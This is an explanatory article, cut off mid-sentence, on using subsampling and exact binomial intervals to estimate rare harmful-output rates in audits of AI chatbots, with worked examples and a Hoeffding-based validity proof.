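# Subsampling confidence intervals for rare-event rates in AI audits

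## What an audit of rare harmful outputs has to estimate

Subsampling is a statistical method for putting a margin of error on an estimate. An analyst recomputes the estimate on many smaller subsets of the data and uses the spread of the results to judge how far the original estimate may be from the true value. In an audit of an AI system, the estimate is usually the rate at which the system produces some kind of harmful output, such as help with a crime or encouragement of self-harm. Developers train their models to avoid such outputs, so the rate is usually low and auditors have few cases to count.

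Suppose auditors sample 10,000 responses from a chatbot, and a judge (a person or another model) counts five of them as harmful, a rate of 0.05%. A second sample of 10,000 from the same chatbot might well contain two harmful responses, or nine. So the true rate could be higher or lower than 0.05%, and for a safety decision the auditors mostly need to know how much higher it could be.

Even low failure rates matter because deployed systems answer so many requests. A chatbot that gives a billion responses a day and fails once in a million produces 1,000 harmful outputs a day. A billion is modest for the largest services. Users were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Its developer, OpenAI, had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has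 more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

A model can also look safe in a small test and fail in a larger one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%, and some requests yielded a harmful output only after 10,000 samples or more. Because all the requests were harmful, these shares don't indicate how often the models give harmful answers in ordinary use, but they show how much a test with one answer per request can miss.

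### The rate and the event count

An event is an output that the audit's judge counts as harmful. The rate, p, is the true probability that an output is an event. The event count, S, is the number of events the auditors find among n audited outputs, and S/n is the observed rate. The expected count, np, is the average number of events per audit over many audits of n outputs. In the example, n is 10,000, S is 5, and p is unknown.

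The value of p depends on how the auditors choose the inputs. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, by Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), p is the probability of a harmful response to a single fixed prompt. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), p is an average over ordinary traffic. They drew user turns uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next response. A rate for one prompt can be a very poor guide to such an average. Angell and colleagues estimated that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to one request about belittling people for their gender about five times in a trillion, but 1.5 times in a thousand for the worst of 25 rewordings.

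The measured rate also depends on the judge. Williams and colleagues say that their rates describe the output of a fixed grading procedure, which may be imperfect. When events are rare, even a very good judge can distort the estimate. A judge that wrongly flags one in 2,000 harmless responses would produce about five false events in 10,000 responses, enough to account for the whole finding in the example. An interval computed from the labels alone does not correct for this.

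Once the inputs and the judge are fixed, precision depends mainly on the event count. If the outputs are independent, the observed rate has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error, which is close to 1/√(np) when p is small. Auditors don't know np, but they can estimate it with the observed count S. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, Bai and Lam (2023) give the relative half-width of the usual textbook interval (half its width divided by the estimate) as of order 1/√S. For a 95% interval, it is about 2/√S. Five events in 10,000 outputs and five events in 10 million therefore give about the same relative precision, although the second rate is a thousand times lower. To estimate a rate of 0.05% to within a tenth of its value at 95% confidence, auditors would need about 384 events, and hence about 768,000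 outputs.

Real audits run into this limit. Williams and colleagues measured misbehavior after the release of GPT-5.4 and found 63.4 cases of harassment per 100,000 responses, close to the rate in the example, but only 3.7 cases of unsafe help with self-harm. In a sample of 700,000 responses, about the size of their full collection, those rates would produce roughly 444 cases of harassment and 26 of unsafe self-harm help. The margin of error would be about 9% of the rate for harassment and 38% for self-harm. An audit of 10,000 responses would find no cases of unsafe self-harm help about 69% of the time.

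The reliability of a comparison between models depends on the count in the same way. OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A halving like this could easily be luck if the models received 5 and 10 flags, but not if they received 100 and 200.

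### Coverage and the upper limit

A confidence interval is a range that the auditors compute from the data by a fixed rule. Its coverage is the share of repeated audits in which the interval contains the true rate. A rule with a nominal level of 95% should have coverage of at least 95%. Bai and Lam call an interval valid if its coverage reaches the nominal level. They also compare intervals by width, because the interval from 0% to 100% is always valid but gives the auditors no information about the rate.

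A two-sided 95% interval usually allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A one-sided interval has only one informative end and allows the full 5% there. Safety claims usually rest on the upper limit, because a claim such as "fewer than one response in 1,000 is harmful" is about how high the rate could be. For the same data and nominal level, the one-sided upper limit is lower than the two-sided one, so an audit report should state which it gives.

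### The exact interval as a yardstick

When outputs are independent and share the same p, the event count follows the binomial distribution, and the auditors can compute an interval from that distribution without any approximation. This is the exact interval, or Clopper-Pearson interval. For a nominal level of 1−α, its lower end p_L and upper end p_U solve

$$\sum_{k=S}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^{\,k}(1-p_L)^{n-k}=\frac{\alpha}{2},\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{S}\binom{n}{k}p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{n-k}=\frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

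The first sum is the probability of S or more events if the true rate is p_L, and the second is the probability of S or fewer events if the true rate is p_U. When α is 5%, the upper limit is therefore the rate at which the probability of S or fewer events is 2.5%.

For five harmful outputs in a sample of 10,000, the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.016% to 0.117%. If the true rate were 0.117%, an audit of this size would find 11.7 events on average, and five or fewer one time in 40. The one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.105%. For a service with a billion responses a day, the two-sided interval corresponds to about 160,000 to 1.2 million harmful outputs daily. The upper end of that interval is 2.3 times the observed rate. With 50 events it would be 1.32 times, and with 500 events 1.09 times. Angell and colleagues apply the same interval to their estimates from 10,000 samples, where ten events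 give a range from 0.048% to 0.18% (their footnote misprints the upper end as 1.8 × 10⁻⁴).

The guarantee holds at every sample size, but it makes the interval somewhat wider. Event counts are whole numbers, so coverage generally cannot be exactly 95%, and the exact interval keeps it above that level. At a true rate of 3.7 per 100,000, for example, the exact interval from 10,000 outputs covers the truth about 99.4% of the time. Nazeri and colleagues also criticize the interval because its lower end stays at zero until the first event appears, and then both ends jump. That matters for proving that a model is sometimes harmful, but much less for a claim about the upper limit. Bai and Lam found the exact interval the narrowest of the valid ones they compared, and they recommend it to anyone who needs the nominal level guaranteed. Other methods produce narrower intervals but give up part of that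 guarantee.

If the rate of harmful outputs is p, the probability of finding none in a sample of n is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 1−0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n and is known as the rule of three. With zero events in 10,000 outputs, the limit is about 0.03%, so a system producing a billion responses a day could still produce about 300,000 harmful ones. To bring the limit down to one in a million, auditors would need three million outputs without a single event. Reading zero events as zero risk is an old mistake in medicine, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the standard warning against it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

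The constant changes with the confidence level. *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a service for estimating how many records in a database match a description, uses a 90% level and gets 2.303/n. The two-sided formula in Nazeri and colleagues gives about 3.7/n at 95%, because it assigns half of the 5% error to the lower bound.

Auditors may also need to see an event several times before they notice a pattern. Williams and colleagues wanted to rule out new kinds of misbehavior in about 700,000 conversations, where the rule of three would give a limit of 0.0004%. They assumed their search would reliably catch a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten such kinds. These assumptions gave a threshold of 0.00286%, nearly seven times higher. They add that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10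 million. For failures that rare, other researchers deliberately make harmful outputs more common and correct for this with importance sampling.

### The bootstrap and subsampling

The binomial formula covers a simple proportion of independent outputs. For other estimates or kinds of data, auditors can use methods that resample the audited outputs. In the bootstrap, they draw a new data set of size n with replacement, so some outputs appear several times and others not at all. They recompute the estimate, repeat this thousands of times and measure the spread. In the example, each bootstrap data set holds 10,000 outputs and five events on average, and the middle 95% of the recomputed rates runs from about 0.01% to 0.10%. If the original sample holds no events, neither does any data set drawn from it. In *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026), 256 simulated runs of a task with a true success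 probability of 1 in 70 produced no successes, and the bootstrap band had zero width.

In subsampling, auditors draw subsamples of b outputs without replacement, where b is much smaller than n. They might take 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs, compute the rate, put the outputs back and repeat with another 1,000. Rates from subsamples vary more than rates from full-size samples, so the auditors rescale the differences between the subsample estimates and the full-sample estimate. The rescaled differences form the subsampling distribution, and the auditors compute the interval from its percentiles. In the example, a subsample contains half an event on average, which suggests that the method may work poorly when events are rare.

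"Subsampling" has other meanings in work on AI and large data sets. People may say that they "subsample" a company's logs when they pick some conversations for human review. That choice determines which outputs enter the audit, and it happens before there is any estimate to put an interval on. In computational statistics, subsampling can also mean thinning a very large data set so that a model becomes practical to fit. *Optimal Subsampling for Large Sample Logistic Regression* (Wang, Zhu and Ma, 2017) does this for logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, and favors the most informative data points in order to approximate the full-data estimate with less computation. An auditor who subsamples for inference already has the full-data estimate and wants to know how far it may be from the true value.

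### When outputs are not independent

The exact interval's guarantee requires independent outputs, which real audits often lack. The independence assumption is safest when auditors generate each response afresh from one fixed prompt and want to know the rate for that prompt alone. It is also reasonable when they draw conversations at random from a large pool and generate one response to each, although a single heavy user could contribute several conversations. But auditors with few prompts may generate many responses to each, and the responses in such a group, called a cluster, tend to fail together. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing model evaluations, warns that treating repeated responses to one question as independent understates the error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) illustrates clustering with reading tests in which several questions concern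 the same passage.

Suppose the 10,000 responses came from 100 prompts with 100 responses each, and all five events came from one prompt. The auditors have found one failing prompt in 100, and a fresh set of 100 prompts could easily contain none or two. The interval from 0.016% to 0.117% would be too narrow, because it treats the five events as independent. Analysts usually correct for this by computing standard errors by cluster or resampling whole clusters in the bootstrap. These methods also tend to understate the error when there are few clusters, according to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), and evaluation sets for language models often draw on only two to ten sources.

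## How a subsampling interval is built

Suppose auditors have n independent outputs with S events among them and want a 95% interval around the observed rate S/n. Politis, Romano and Wolf (2001), in *On the Asymptotic Theory of Subsampling*, set out the method for almost any estimator that gives a value both for a sample of size n and for a smaller one. For a rate of harmful outputs, the steps are:

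1. Choose a subsample size b, much smaller than n.
2. Take every possible subset of b outputs, or a large number of subsets at random.
3. Compute the rate in each subset, K/b, where K is the number of events in it.
4. Subtract the full-sample rate S/n from each of these rates.
5. Multiply each difference by √b. The results form the subsampling distribution.
6. Find the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of that distribution, c_low and c_high. These are the values that cut off the lowest and the highest 2.5% of the results.
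7. Divide both quantiles by √n.
8. Subtract them from S/n. The interval runs from S/n − c_high/√n to S/n − c_low/√n.

In the last step, the quantiles swap sides, so the high quantile sets the lower end of the interval and the low quantile sets the upper end. They swap because if some subsets have rates far above the full-sample rate, the full-sample rate may itself be too high compared with the true rate. Geyer (2006), in *5601 Notes*, carries out steps 4 to 8 in three lines of R code.

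The example in this section is an audit with plenty of events. It found 400 harmful outputs among 40,000, an observed rate of 1%, and each subsample contains 2,000 outputs. A subsample has 20 events on average. One that happens to have 26 has a rate of 1.3%, which is 0.3 percentage points above the full-sample rate. Multiplying 0.003 by √2,000 gives 0.134, and dividing that by √40,000, or 200, gives 0.00067. So an error of 0.3 points in a sample of 2,000 corresponds to one of about 0.07 points in a sample of 40,000.

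The number of subsets in this example has more than 3,400 digits, so the auditors could not go through them all, but they can use a random selection instead. Lehmann and Romano (2022), in *Bootstrap and Subsampling Methods*, prove that the interval remains valid in large samples if the number of random subsets also grows without limit. A few thousand subsets can still leave some noise in the endpoints. With 1,000 random subsets in the example, the auditors would have about a one in five chance of getting 28 events for the upper quantile of K instead of the correct 29. With 10,000, they would almost never make that mistake.

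For data with a time order, such as a log of successive conversations, analysts use only runs of b consecutive outputs. There are n − b + 1 of these runs, or 38,001 in the example. Lehmann and Romano suggest that using consecutive runs may be worthwhile even when independence seems reasonable, in case neighboring outputs resemble each other.

### Why the method needs a rate of convergence

The middle 95% of the subset rates in the example runs from 0.6% to 1.45%. That range reflects how much the rate varies between audits of 2,000 outputs, so it is far too wide for an audit of 40,000. Steps 5 and 7 together shrink it by multiplying each difference by √(b/n) = √(1/20), or about 0.22.

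The factor is right because the standard deviation of an observed rate is proportional to one over the square root of the sample size. Statisticians call √n the estimator's rate of convergence, which is unrelated to the event rate p. Other estimators have different rates of convergence. Geyer gives the example of estimating the upper end of a uniform distribution that starts at zero, using the largest value in the sample. The error of that estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the correct factor for samples of 2,000 and 40,000 would be 0.05. For an estimator whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/3), the factor would be 0.37. Using √n would make the interval more than four times as wide as it should be in the first case and about 40% too narrow in the second.

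So the analyst needs to know the rate of convergence, though not the shape of the distribution. If the rate of convergence is unknown, subsampling can also supply an estimate of it. Suppose it is n^β, with β unknown. The distance between two quantiles of the unscaled differences then shrinks roughly in proportion to b^(−β), and taking logarithms gives a straight line:

$$\log(\text{distance between quantiles}) \approx -\beta \log b + \text{constant}.$$

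The analyst repeats the subsampling at several values of b and fits the line, whose slope is −β. Geyer illustrates this with 10,000 values from a uniform distribution and subsample sizes of 40, 60, 90 and 135. He draws each smaller subsample from the next larger one to make comparisons between sizes less noisy.

In the audit, the standard deviation of the subset rates is 0.31 percentage points at b = 1,000 and 0.15 points at b = 4,000. Fitting a line through those two sizes gives β of about 0.53. This is slightly above the true 0.5 because a larger subset shares more of its outputs with the full sample and so stays closer to the full-sample rate. Auditors who want a plain rate should use √n. For less familiar estimators, R software described on RDocumentation fits the line to either the variance or distances between quantiles. The choice of subsample sizes can affect the accuracy of the result,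 according to RDocumentation. *Inference in the presence of unknown rates* (Dong, Otsu and Taylor, 2025) extends the approach to rates of convergence that include logarithms of n.

### The shortcut for a plain rate

For a plain event rate, the auditors don't need to draw any subsets. Drawing b outputs without replacement from n outputs that include S events is the same as drawing balls from an urn, and the number of events K follows the hypergeometric distribution:

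$$P(K=k)=\frac{\binom{S}{k}\binom{n-S}{b-k}}{\binom{n}{b}}.$$

The denominator is the number of subsets of size b, and the numerator is the number of those with exactly k events. The formula therefore gives the same result as going through every subset, with no simulation noise. *Subsampling, Symmetrization, and Robust Interpolation* (Politis, Romano and Wolf, 1999) also describes subsampling, for independent data in general, as sampling without replacement from a finite population. Here, the population is the audited sample.

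The endpoints follow directly. Let K_low and K_high be the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of K. The rescaled difference √b(K/b − S/n) rises with K, so its quantiles are

$$c_{\text{low}}=\sqrt b\left(\frac{K_{\text{low}}}{b}-\frac Sn\right),\qquad c_{\text{high}}=\sqrt b\left(\frac{K_{\text{high}}}{b}-\frac Sn\right).$$

Dividing by √n and subtracting from the observed rate gives

$$\text{lower}=\frac Sn-\sqrt{\frac bn}\left(\frac{K_{\text{high}}}{b}-\frac Sn\right),\qquad \text{upper}=\frac Sn+\sqrt{\frac bn}\left(\frac Sn-\frac{K_{\text{low}}}{b}\right).$$

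In the example, K has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4.3. The probability of 11 or fewer events is 1.9%, and the probability of 12 or fewer is 3.5%, so K_low is 12. At the other end, the probability of 28 or fewer is 97.0% and that of 29 or fewer is 98.1%, so K_high is 29. In R, the command `qhyper(c(0.025, 0.975), 400, 39600, 2000)` returns both numbers. The endpoints are

$$0.01-0.2236\times(0.0145-0.01)=0.00899,\qquad 0.01+0.2236\times(0.01-0.006)=0.01089.$$

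The subsampling interval therefore runs from 0.90% to 1.09%. The exact interval for the same data runs from 0.90% to 1.10%, so with 400 events the two methods nearly agree.

The two intervals differ slightly but systematically in the third decimal. The subsampling interval, 0.899% to 1.089%, extends further below the observed rate than above it, while the exact interval, 0.905% to 1.102%, extends further above. The subsampling interval is therefore less cautious for a safety claim, because its upper limit is lower. The exact method tests each candidate rate against that rate's own binomial distribution, and the event count scatters more at higher rates, whereas the subsampling method applies the scatter at the observed rate to every candidate. The distribution of K also has a longer tail toward high counts, which step 8 turns into a longer arm toward low rates.

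Some of the difference comes from rounding. K is a whole number, and raising it by one moves an endpoint by 1/√(bn). That is 0.011 percentage points in the example, almost as much as the gap between the two upper limits.

The shortcut works because K alone determines the rate in a subset. If outputs carry unequal weights, or if the auditors want the rate in the worst of several categories, they must draw subsets and recompute the estimate on each one. The shortcut also fails when the subsets are runs of consecutive outputs, because those runs are only some of the possible subsets of size b.

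### Versions of the interval

The interval above is equal-tailed, meaning it aims for a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Politis and colleagues also describe a symmetric version, in which the auditors ignore the sign of the differences. They take the 95% quantile of √b|K/b − S/n|, divide it by √n, and extend the interval that far on either side of S/n. In the example, 95.1% of subsets have between 12 and 28 events, within 8 of the mean, so the interval is 1% plus or minus 0.089 points. Politis and colleagues cite a 1988 result by Peter Hall that symmetric bootstrap intervals can have better coverage than equal-tailed ones, and can sometimes be shorter even when the distribution is lopsided. For a rare event, though, the true uncertainty usually extends further above the estimate than below it, which a symmetric interval can't reflect.

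For a one-sided 95% upper limit, the auditors use the 5% quantile of K. In the example, that quantile is 13 events, which gives a limit of 1.078%. The exact one-sided limit is 1.086%.

Another version replaces √n in step 7 with √n − √b. Politis and colleagues introduced it to deal with a flaw in step 4. Ideally, the auditors would measure each subset's deviation from the true rate p, but they don't know p and use S/n instead. Let u be the upper quantile they would have found with p. Using S/n shifts every rescaled difference by the same amount, so

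$$u=c_{\text{high}}+\sqrt b\left(\frac Sn-p\right).$$

In large samples, the inequality √n(S/n − p) ≤ u holds with about the intended probability. Substituting for u and collecting terms gives

$$(\sqrt n-\sqrt b)\left(\frac Sn-p\right)\le c_{\text{high}},$$

and solving for p gives a lower end of S/n − c_high/(√n − √b). The upper end follows in the same way from c_low.

This removes one technical condition, that the rate of convergence at b must become negligible relative to the rate at n. Lehmann and Romano mention an unusual case where the condition fails because the estimator's rate of convergence is only log n and b is a power of n. For an event rate, the condition holds whenever b/n tends to zero, so the two versions agree in the limit.

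At realistic sizes they can differ considerably. In the example, √n − √b is 155 instead of 200, and the interval widens by 29%, to between 0.870% and 1.115%. This is wider than necessary because the derivation relies on u being nearly fixed, but when b is 5% of n, u still moves noticeably with the observed rate. If the observed rate had a normal distribution, a nominal 95% interval of this version would cover the true rate about 98.6% of the time.

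The original version errs slightly the other way. Subsets overlap with the full sample, so their rates stay a little closer to S/n than rates from fresh samples would to p. The variance of the differences is too small by a factor of 1 − b/n, and the interval is too narrow by the square root of that factor. In the example, the interval is 2.5% too narrow, which would lower the coverage to about 94.4%, again for a normal distribution. The standard remedy in survey statistics is the finite population correction, which Politis and colleagues highly recommend in their 1999 paper. In step 5, the auditors then multiply by √r instead of √b, where 1/r = 1/b − 1/n. With b = 2,000 and n = 40,000, r is about 2,105 and the interval becomes 0.897% to 1.092%.

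The 1999 paper also studentizes the differences, dividing each one by an estimate of the standard deviation from the same subset. For a rate, that estimate is the square root of (K/b)(1 − K/b). Before step 7, the auditors multiply the quantiles of the studentized differences by the same estimate computed from the full sample. A subset with few events also has a small estimated standard deviation, so dividing by it makes the subset's shortfall relatively larger and raises the upper limit. The studentized interval in the example is 0.916% to 1.115%, which extends further above the observed rate than below it, as the exact interval does. Studentizing fails if a subset has no events, because its estimated standard deviation is then zero.

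| Method | 95% interval for 400 events in 40,000 outputs |
|---|---|
| Equal-tailed subsampling | 0.899% to 1.089% |
| Symmetric subsampling | 0.911% to 1.089% |
| Equal-tailed, dividing by √n − √b | 0.870% to 1.115% |
| Equal-tailed, finite population correction | 0.897% to 1.092% |
| Equal-tailed, studentized | 0.916% to 1.115% |
| Exact interval | 0.905% to 1.102% |

All the subsampling rows use b = 2,000. The upper limits differ by less than 0.03 percentage points, which would rarely change a decision about a rate of 1%. An audit report should still name the version it used, because an auditor who tried several and reported the lowest upper limit would no longer have a 95% confidence procedure.

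### Where the method came from

Statisticians were judging estimates by comparing parts of the data before computers made this practical. In the 1940s the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis ran large surveys of crop yields. *A Short Prehistory of the Bootstrap* (Hall, 2003) describes how he divided the plots to be surveyed in each zone of the state of Bihar into two equal batches, which he called interpenetrating subsamples. He scattered both batches at random across the same land and sent different teams to survey them. The difference between the two estimates gave him an immediate idea of the margin of error, including errors made by the teams. The arithmetic is close to that of subsampling with b = n/2. For independent data, half the difference between two half-sample means has the same standard deviation as the error of the combined mean, so it needs no further rescaling.

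The jackknife, which Maurice Quenouille and John Tukey developed between 1949 and 1958, measures bias and variance by recomputing an estimate with one observation left out at a time. Politis and colleagues note that it is closely related to subsampling with b = n − 1. In 1969 John Hartigan instead used every non-empty subset of the data to obtain exact confidence limits for the center of a symmetric distribution. Babu (1992) points out in *Subsample and Half-Sample Methods* that choosing among all subsets at random is like tossing a fair coin for each observation. Nearly all of Hartigan's subsets therefore contain about half the data, which makes his method closely related to half-sampling.

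Bradley Efron's 1979 bootstrap was designed to estimate the whole sampling distribution, not only its variance, and researchers working with subsets soon pursued the same goal. In *On the Asymptotic Properties of the Jackknife Histogram*, Wu (1990) studied the histogram of estimates produced by leaving out d observations at a time. For a sample mean, he showed that this histogram approaches the normal curve if and only if the numbers of observations left out and kept both grow without limit. His results covered means and other estimators that behave much like them.

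In *Large Sample Confidence Regions Based on Subsamples under Minimal Assumptions*, Politis and Romano (1994) removed the requirement that the limiting distribution be normal. They showed that the intervals are valid in large samples for essentially any estimator that has a limiting distribution after suitable rescaling.

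## Why subsampling works where the bootstrap can fail

Subsampling needs few assumptions because each subset is itself a real sample. If auditors have 40,000 independent outputs from a chatbot and pick 2,000 of them at random without replacement, a smaller audit of the same chatbot could have produced those 2,000. With the bootstrap, auditors instead draw from the 40,000 outputs as if these were everything the chatbot could ever produce. Geyer points out that both methods do something wrong, since subsampling takes samples of the wrong size from the right distribution, while the bootstrap takes samples of the right size from the wrong distribution.

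Subsampling uses samples smaller than the full one, which does little harm if the estimator's rescaled error behaves much the same in samples of 2,000 and 40,000. This happens when the rescaled error's distribution converges to a limit as samples grow and both sizes are already large. The bootstrap draws full-size samples from an estimated distribution, so its accuracy depends on a smoothness condition. The error from using the estimated distribution is small if the estimator behaves much the same under it as under the true one.

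### The bootstrap's smoothness requirement

A plain event rate meets this requirement easily, because a small error in the estimated rate leads to a small error in the interval. Suppose the true rate is 1% and the audit finds 440 events in 40,000 outputs instead of the expected 400. The bootstrap then uses a rate of 1.1%, and its estimate of the standard deviation is about 5% too high.

For other estimators, researchers have to prove that the distribution changes smoothly with the unknown model, and Politis and colleagues note that many papers do this for one situation at a time. *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference* (Lam, 2022) gives a common sufficient condition, which is that the estimator is a Hadamard differentiable function of the data distribution. Roughly, this means that a small change in that distribution changes the estimate approximately in proportion. An average has this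 property, but an estimator with a kink or a jump may not.

The bootstrap can fail for an absolute difference because the absolute value has a kink at zero. Suppose the auditors test two versions of a chatbot and report the absolute difference between their event rates. If the true rates are equal, the true difference is zero and the reported one can only be too high. But the observed difference is almost never exactly zero, and the differences in the bootstrap data sets scatter around it. Many of these data sets have a smaller absolute difference than the original data, which makes it look as if the estimate could also be too low. *Resampling Fewer Than n Observations* (Bickel, Gotze and van Zwet, 1997) works through this failure for the absolute value of a mean. A larger audit doesn't fix the problem, because the observed difference and the bootstrap's scatter shrink together.

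Subsampling avoids the problem because small samples vary more. When each subset is a twentieth the size of the full sample, the subset differences vary about 4.5 times as widely as the full-sample difference. Relative to that spread, the full-sample difference is close to zero, where the kink is, so the subsets reproduce the lopsided errors.

Similar kinks appear when an analyst chooses or weights candidate estimators by how well they fit. *An Averaging Alternative to Pre-Trend Testing* (2026) uses subsampling instead of the ordinary bootstrap, which can fail when two candidates fit equally well in the population.

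Subsampling does not require the smoothness condition. It requires that the rescaled estimator have a limiting distribution, that the subsample size b grow without limit, and that b/n shrink to zero. The rate of convergence at b must also become negligible relative to the rate at n, unless the auditors use the modified interval that divides by √n − √b. Politis and Romano stress that the convergence to the limit need not be uniform. Their result therefore applies to each fixed true rate as n grows, which is weaker than uniform validity, and the difference matters when events are very rare.

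### The concentration argument

The proof by Politis and colleagues begins with a distribution that the auditors could compute only if they knew the true rate p. Let J_b(x) be the probability that a fresh sample of b outputs with K events has a rescaled error √b(K/b − p) of at most x. J_n(x) is the same probability for a sample of n, and it is the one the auditors need for their interval. With p known, they could go through all the subsets of size b and calculate the share whose rescaled error is at most x:

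$$U(x)=\binom{n}{b}^{-1}\sum_i \mathbf 1\left\{\sqrt b\left(\frac{K_i}{b}-p\right)\le x\right\}.$$

Here K_i is the number of events in subset i, and each term in the sum is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Because each subset is a real sample of size b, each term equals 1 with probability J_b(x). U(x) would therefore average exactly J_b(x) over many repeated audits. We still need to show that U(x) is close to J_b(x) in a single audit.

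This would follow from standard results on averages if the subsets were independent, but they overlap. Two random subsets of 2,000 from 40,000 outputs share 100 outputs on average.

U(x) is a U-statistic, which is the average of some function over all subsets of a given size. The sample variance is also a U-statistic, because it equals half the squared difference between two values, averaged over all pairs. Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, extended his inequality for independent values to U-statistics, and Pitcan (2017), in *Concentration Inequalities for U-Statistics*, sets out the argument in detail.

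We can write U(x) as an average of shares computed from independent blocks. We put the outputs in some order and cut them into as many blocks of size b as will fit. This gives k = ⌊n/b⌋ blocks, where the brackets mean rounding down, so 40,000 outputs make 20 blocks of 2,000. The blocks share no outputs, so they are independent. We define V as the share of blocks whose rescaled error is at most x. If we average V over every possible ordering of the outputs, each subset of size b appears as a block equally often, so the result is U(x).

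For example, four outputs form six pairs, and there are three ways to divide the outputs into two pairs: {1,2} and {3,4}; {1,3} and {2,4}; or {1,4} and {2,3}. Each pair occurs in exactly one division, so averaging within each division and then over the three divisions gives the same answer as averaging over all six pairs.

Averaging over orderings cannot make large deviations more serious, at least as measured by a convex function such as the exponential (this is Jensen's inequality). For any s > 0, it follows that

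$$P(U-J_b\ge t)\le e^{-st}\,E\,e^{s(U-J_b)}\le e^{-st}\,E\,e^{s(V-J_b)}\le e^{s^2/(8k)-st}.$$

The left-hand inequality is Markov's, the middle one comes from the averaging, and the last is Hoeffding's bound for an average of k independent values between 0 and 1. The right side is smallest at s = 4kt, where it equals exp(−2kt²). Allowing for deviations in both directions doubles it:

$$P\big(|U(x)-J_b(x)|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\left(-2\left\lfloor\frac nb\right\rfloor t^2\right).$$

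For any fixed t, the bound shrinks to zero as n/b grows. It does not depend on the shape of the estimator's distribution, because the argument uses only the zeros and ones that record whether each subset falls below the threshold. Politis and colleagues also apply the bound to a range of subsample sizes at once by multiplying it by the number of sizes in the range.

The block argument allows a larger b. Pitcan compares the result with a more general inequality, based only on how far U(x) can move when one observation changes, which has n/b² in the exponent instead of n/b. An auditor relying on that inequality would have to keep b well below √n, which is 200 in a sample of 40,000. With the block argument, b only has to be a small fraction of n.

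An analyst could also use only the 20 blocks from one ordering, a method called sample splitting. The same bound would apply, but 20 values are too few to locate a 2.5% quantile. Bickel and colleagues show that using all subsets gives a lower variance than splitting once.

Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the floor from Hoeffding and Bernstein inequalities for finite-population U-statistics*, prove a bound with n/b itself in the exponent, instead of n/b rounded down to a whole number. Their bound applies to samples drawn without replacement from a finite population, such as conversations drawn from a company's fixed log for an audit. Wang, Guo and Ramon had already removed the rounding for independent data in 2017. The gain can approach a factor of two in the exponent when b is a large fraction of n, but it is negligible for the small subsets used in subsampling. For example,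 with n = 169, b = 10 and t = 0.3, the bound falls from 0.056 to 0.048.

Researchers have adapted the proof to dependent data. *Subsampling Sparse Graphons Under Minimal Assumptions* (Lunde and Sarkar, 2019) does this for networks, using disjoint subsets of nodes as the blocks. For logs in time order, Politis and colleagues replace Hoeffding's bound with one for series in which the dependence between observations fades as the time between them grows.

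### Three sources of error

U(x) differs in two ways from what the auditors have and want. They don't know p, so they subtract S/n from the subset rates instead. And they want the distribution for samples of size n, whereas the subsets have size b. If L(x) is the share of subsets with √b(K_i/b − S/n) of at most x, the total error of the subsampling distribution is

$$L(x)-J_n(x)=\underbrace{U(x)-J_b(x)}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{L(x)-U(x)}_{\text{centering error}}+\underbrace{J_b(x)-J_n(x)}_{\text{size error}}.$$

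Hoeffding's bound controls the sampling error, which arises because the audit holds a limited number of outputs.

The centering error comes from the shift of √b(S/n − p) in every rescaled difference. The standard deviation of this shift is √(b/n) times that of the full sample's rescaled error, or about 22% of it when b is a twentieth of n. For any fixed ε > 0, the probability that the shift is smaller than ε approaches one as b/n shrinks. When it is, L(x) lies between U(x − ε) and U(x + ε), which are close together if the limiting distribution has no jump at x.

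The proof uses the assumption of a limiting distribution to control the size error. If J_b and J_n both approach the same limit, the difference between them shrinks to zero as b and n grow. The proof does not show how fast this happens, because the assumption does not specify a rate of convergence.

A small b keeps the sampling and centering errors low, because it gives many blocks and little shift, but it makes the size error worse. For a rare event, the size error can be severe. At a rate of 0.05%, the chance of seeing no events is about 61% in a sample of 1,000 outputs and less than 1% in a sample of 10,000.

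The proof bounds the sampling and centering errors separately, but for a plain event rate they largely cancel. The earlier example audit had 40,000 outputs, a true rate of 1% and subsets of 2,000. A fresh sample of 2,000 has 20 or fewer events about 56% of the time. The share of the audit's subsets with 20 or fewer is about 74% if the audit finds 360 events and about 38% if it finds 440, so the sampling error is large in both cases. But auditors compare each subset with their own observed rate, not with 1%. The share of subsets at or below the observed rate is about 56% in both cases, which matches the probability for a fresh sample.

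### What the bound guarantees

At realistic sample sizes, the bound is too loose to use directly. With n/b = 20 and t = 0.1, it equals 2 exp(−0.4), or about 1.34, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. With 20 blocks, the bound can only guarantee that U(x) is within 0.30 of J_b(x) in 95% of audits.

To guarantee a distance below 0.025 with 95% probability, the number of blocks has to be at least

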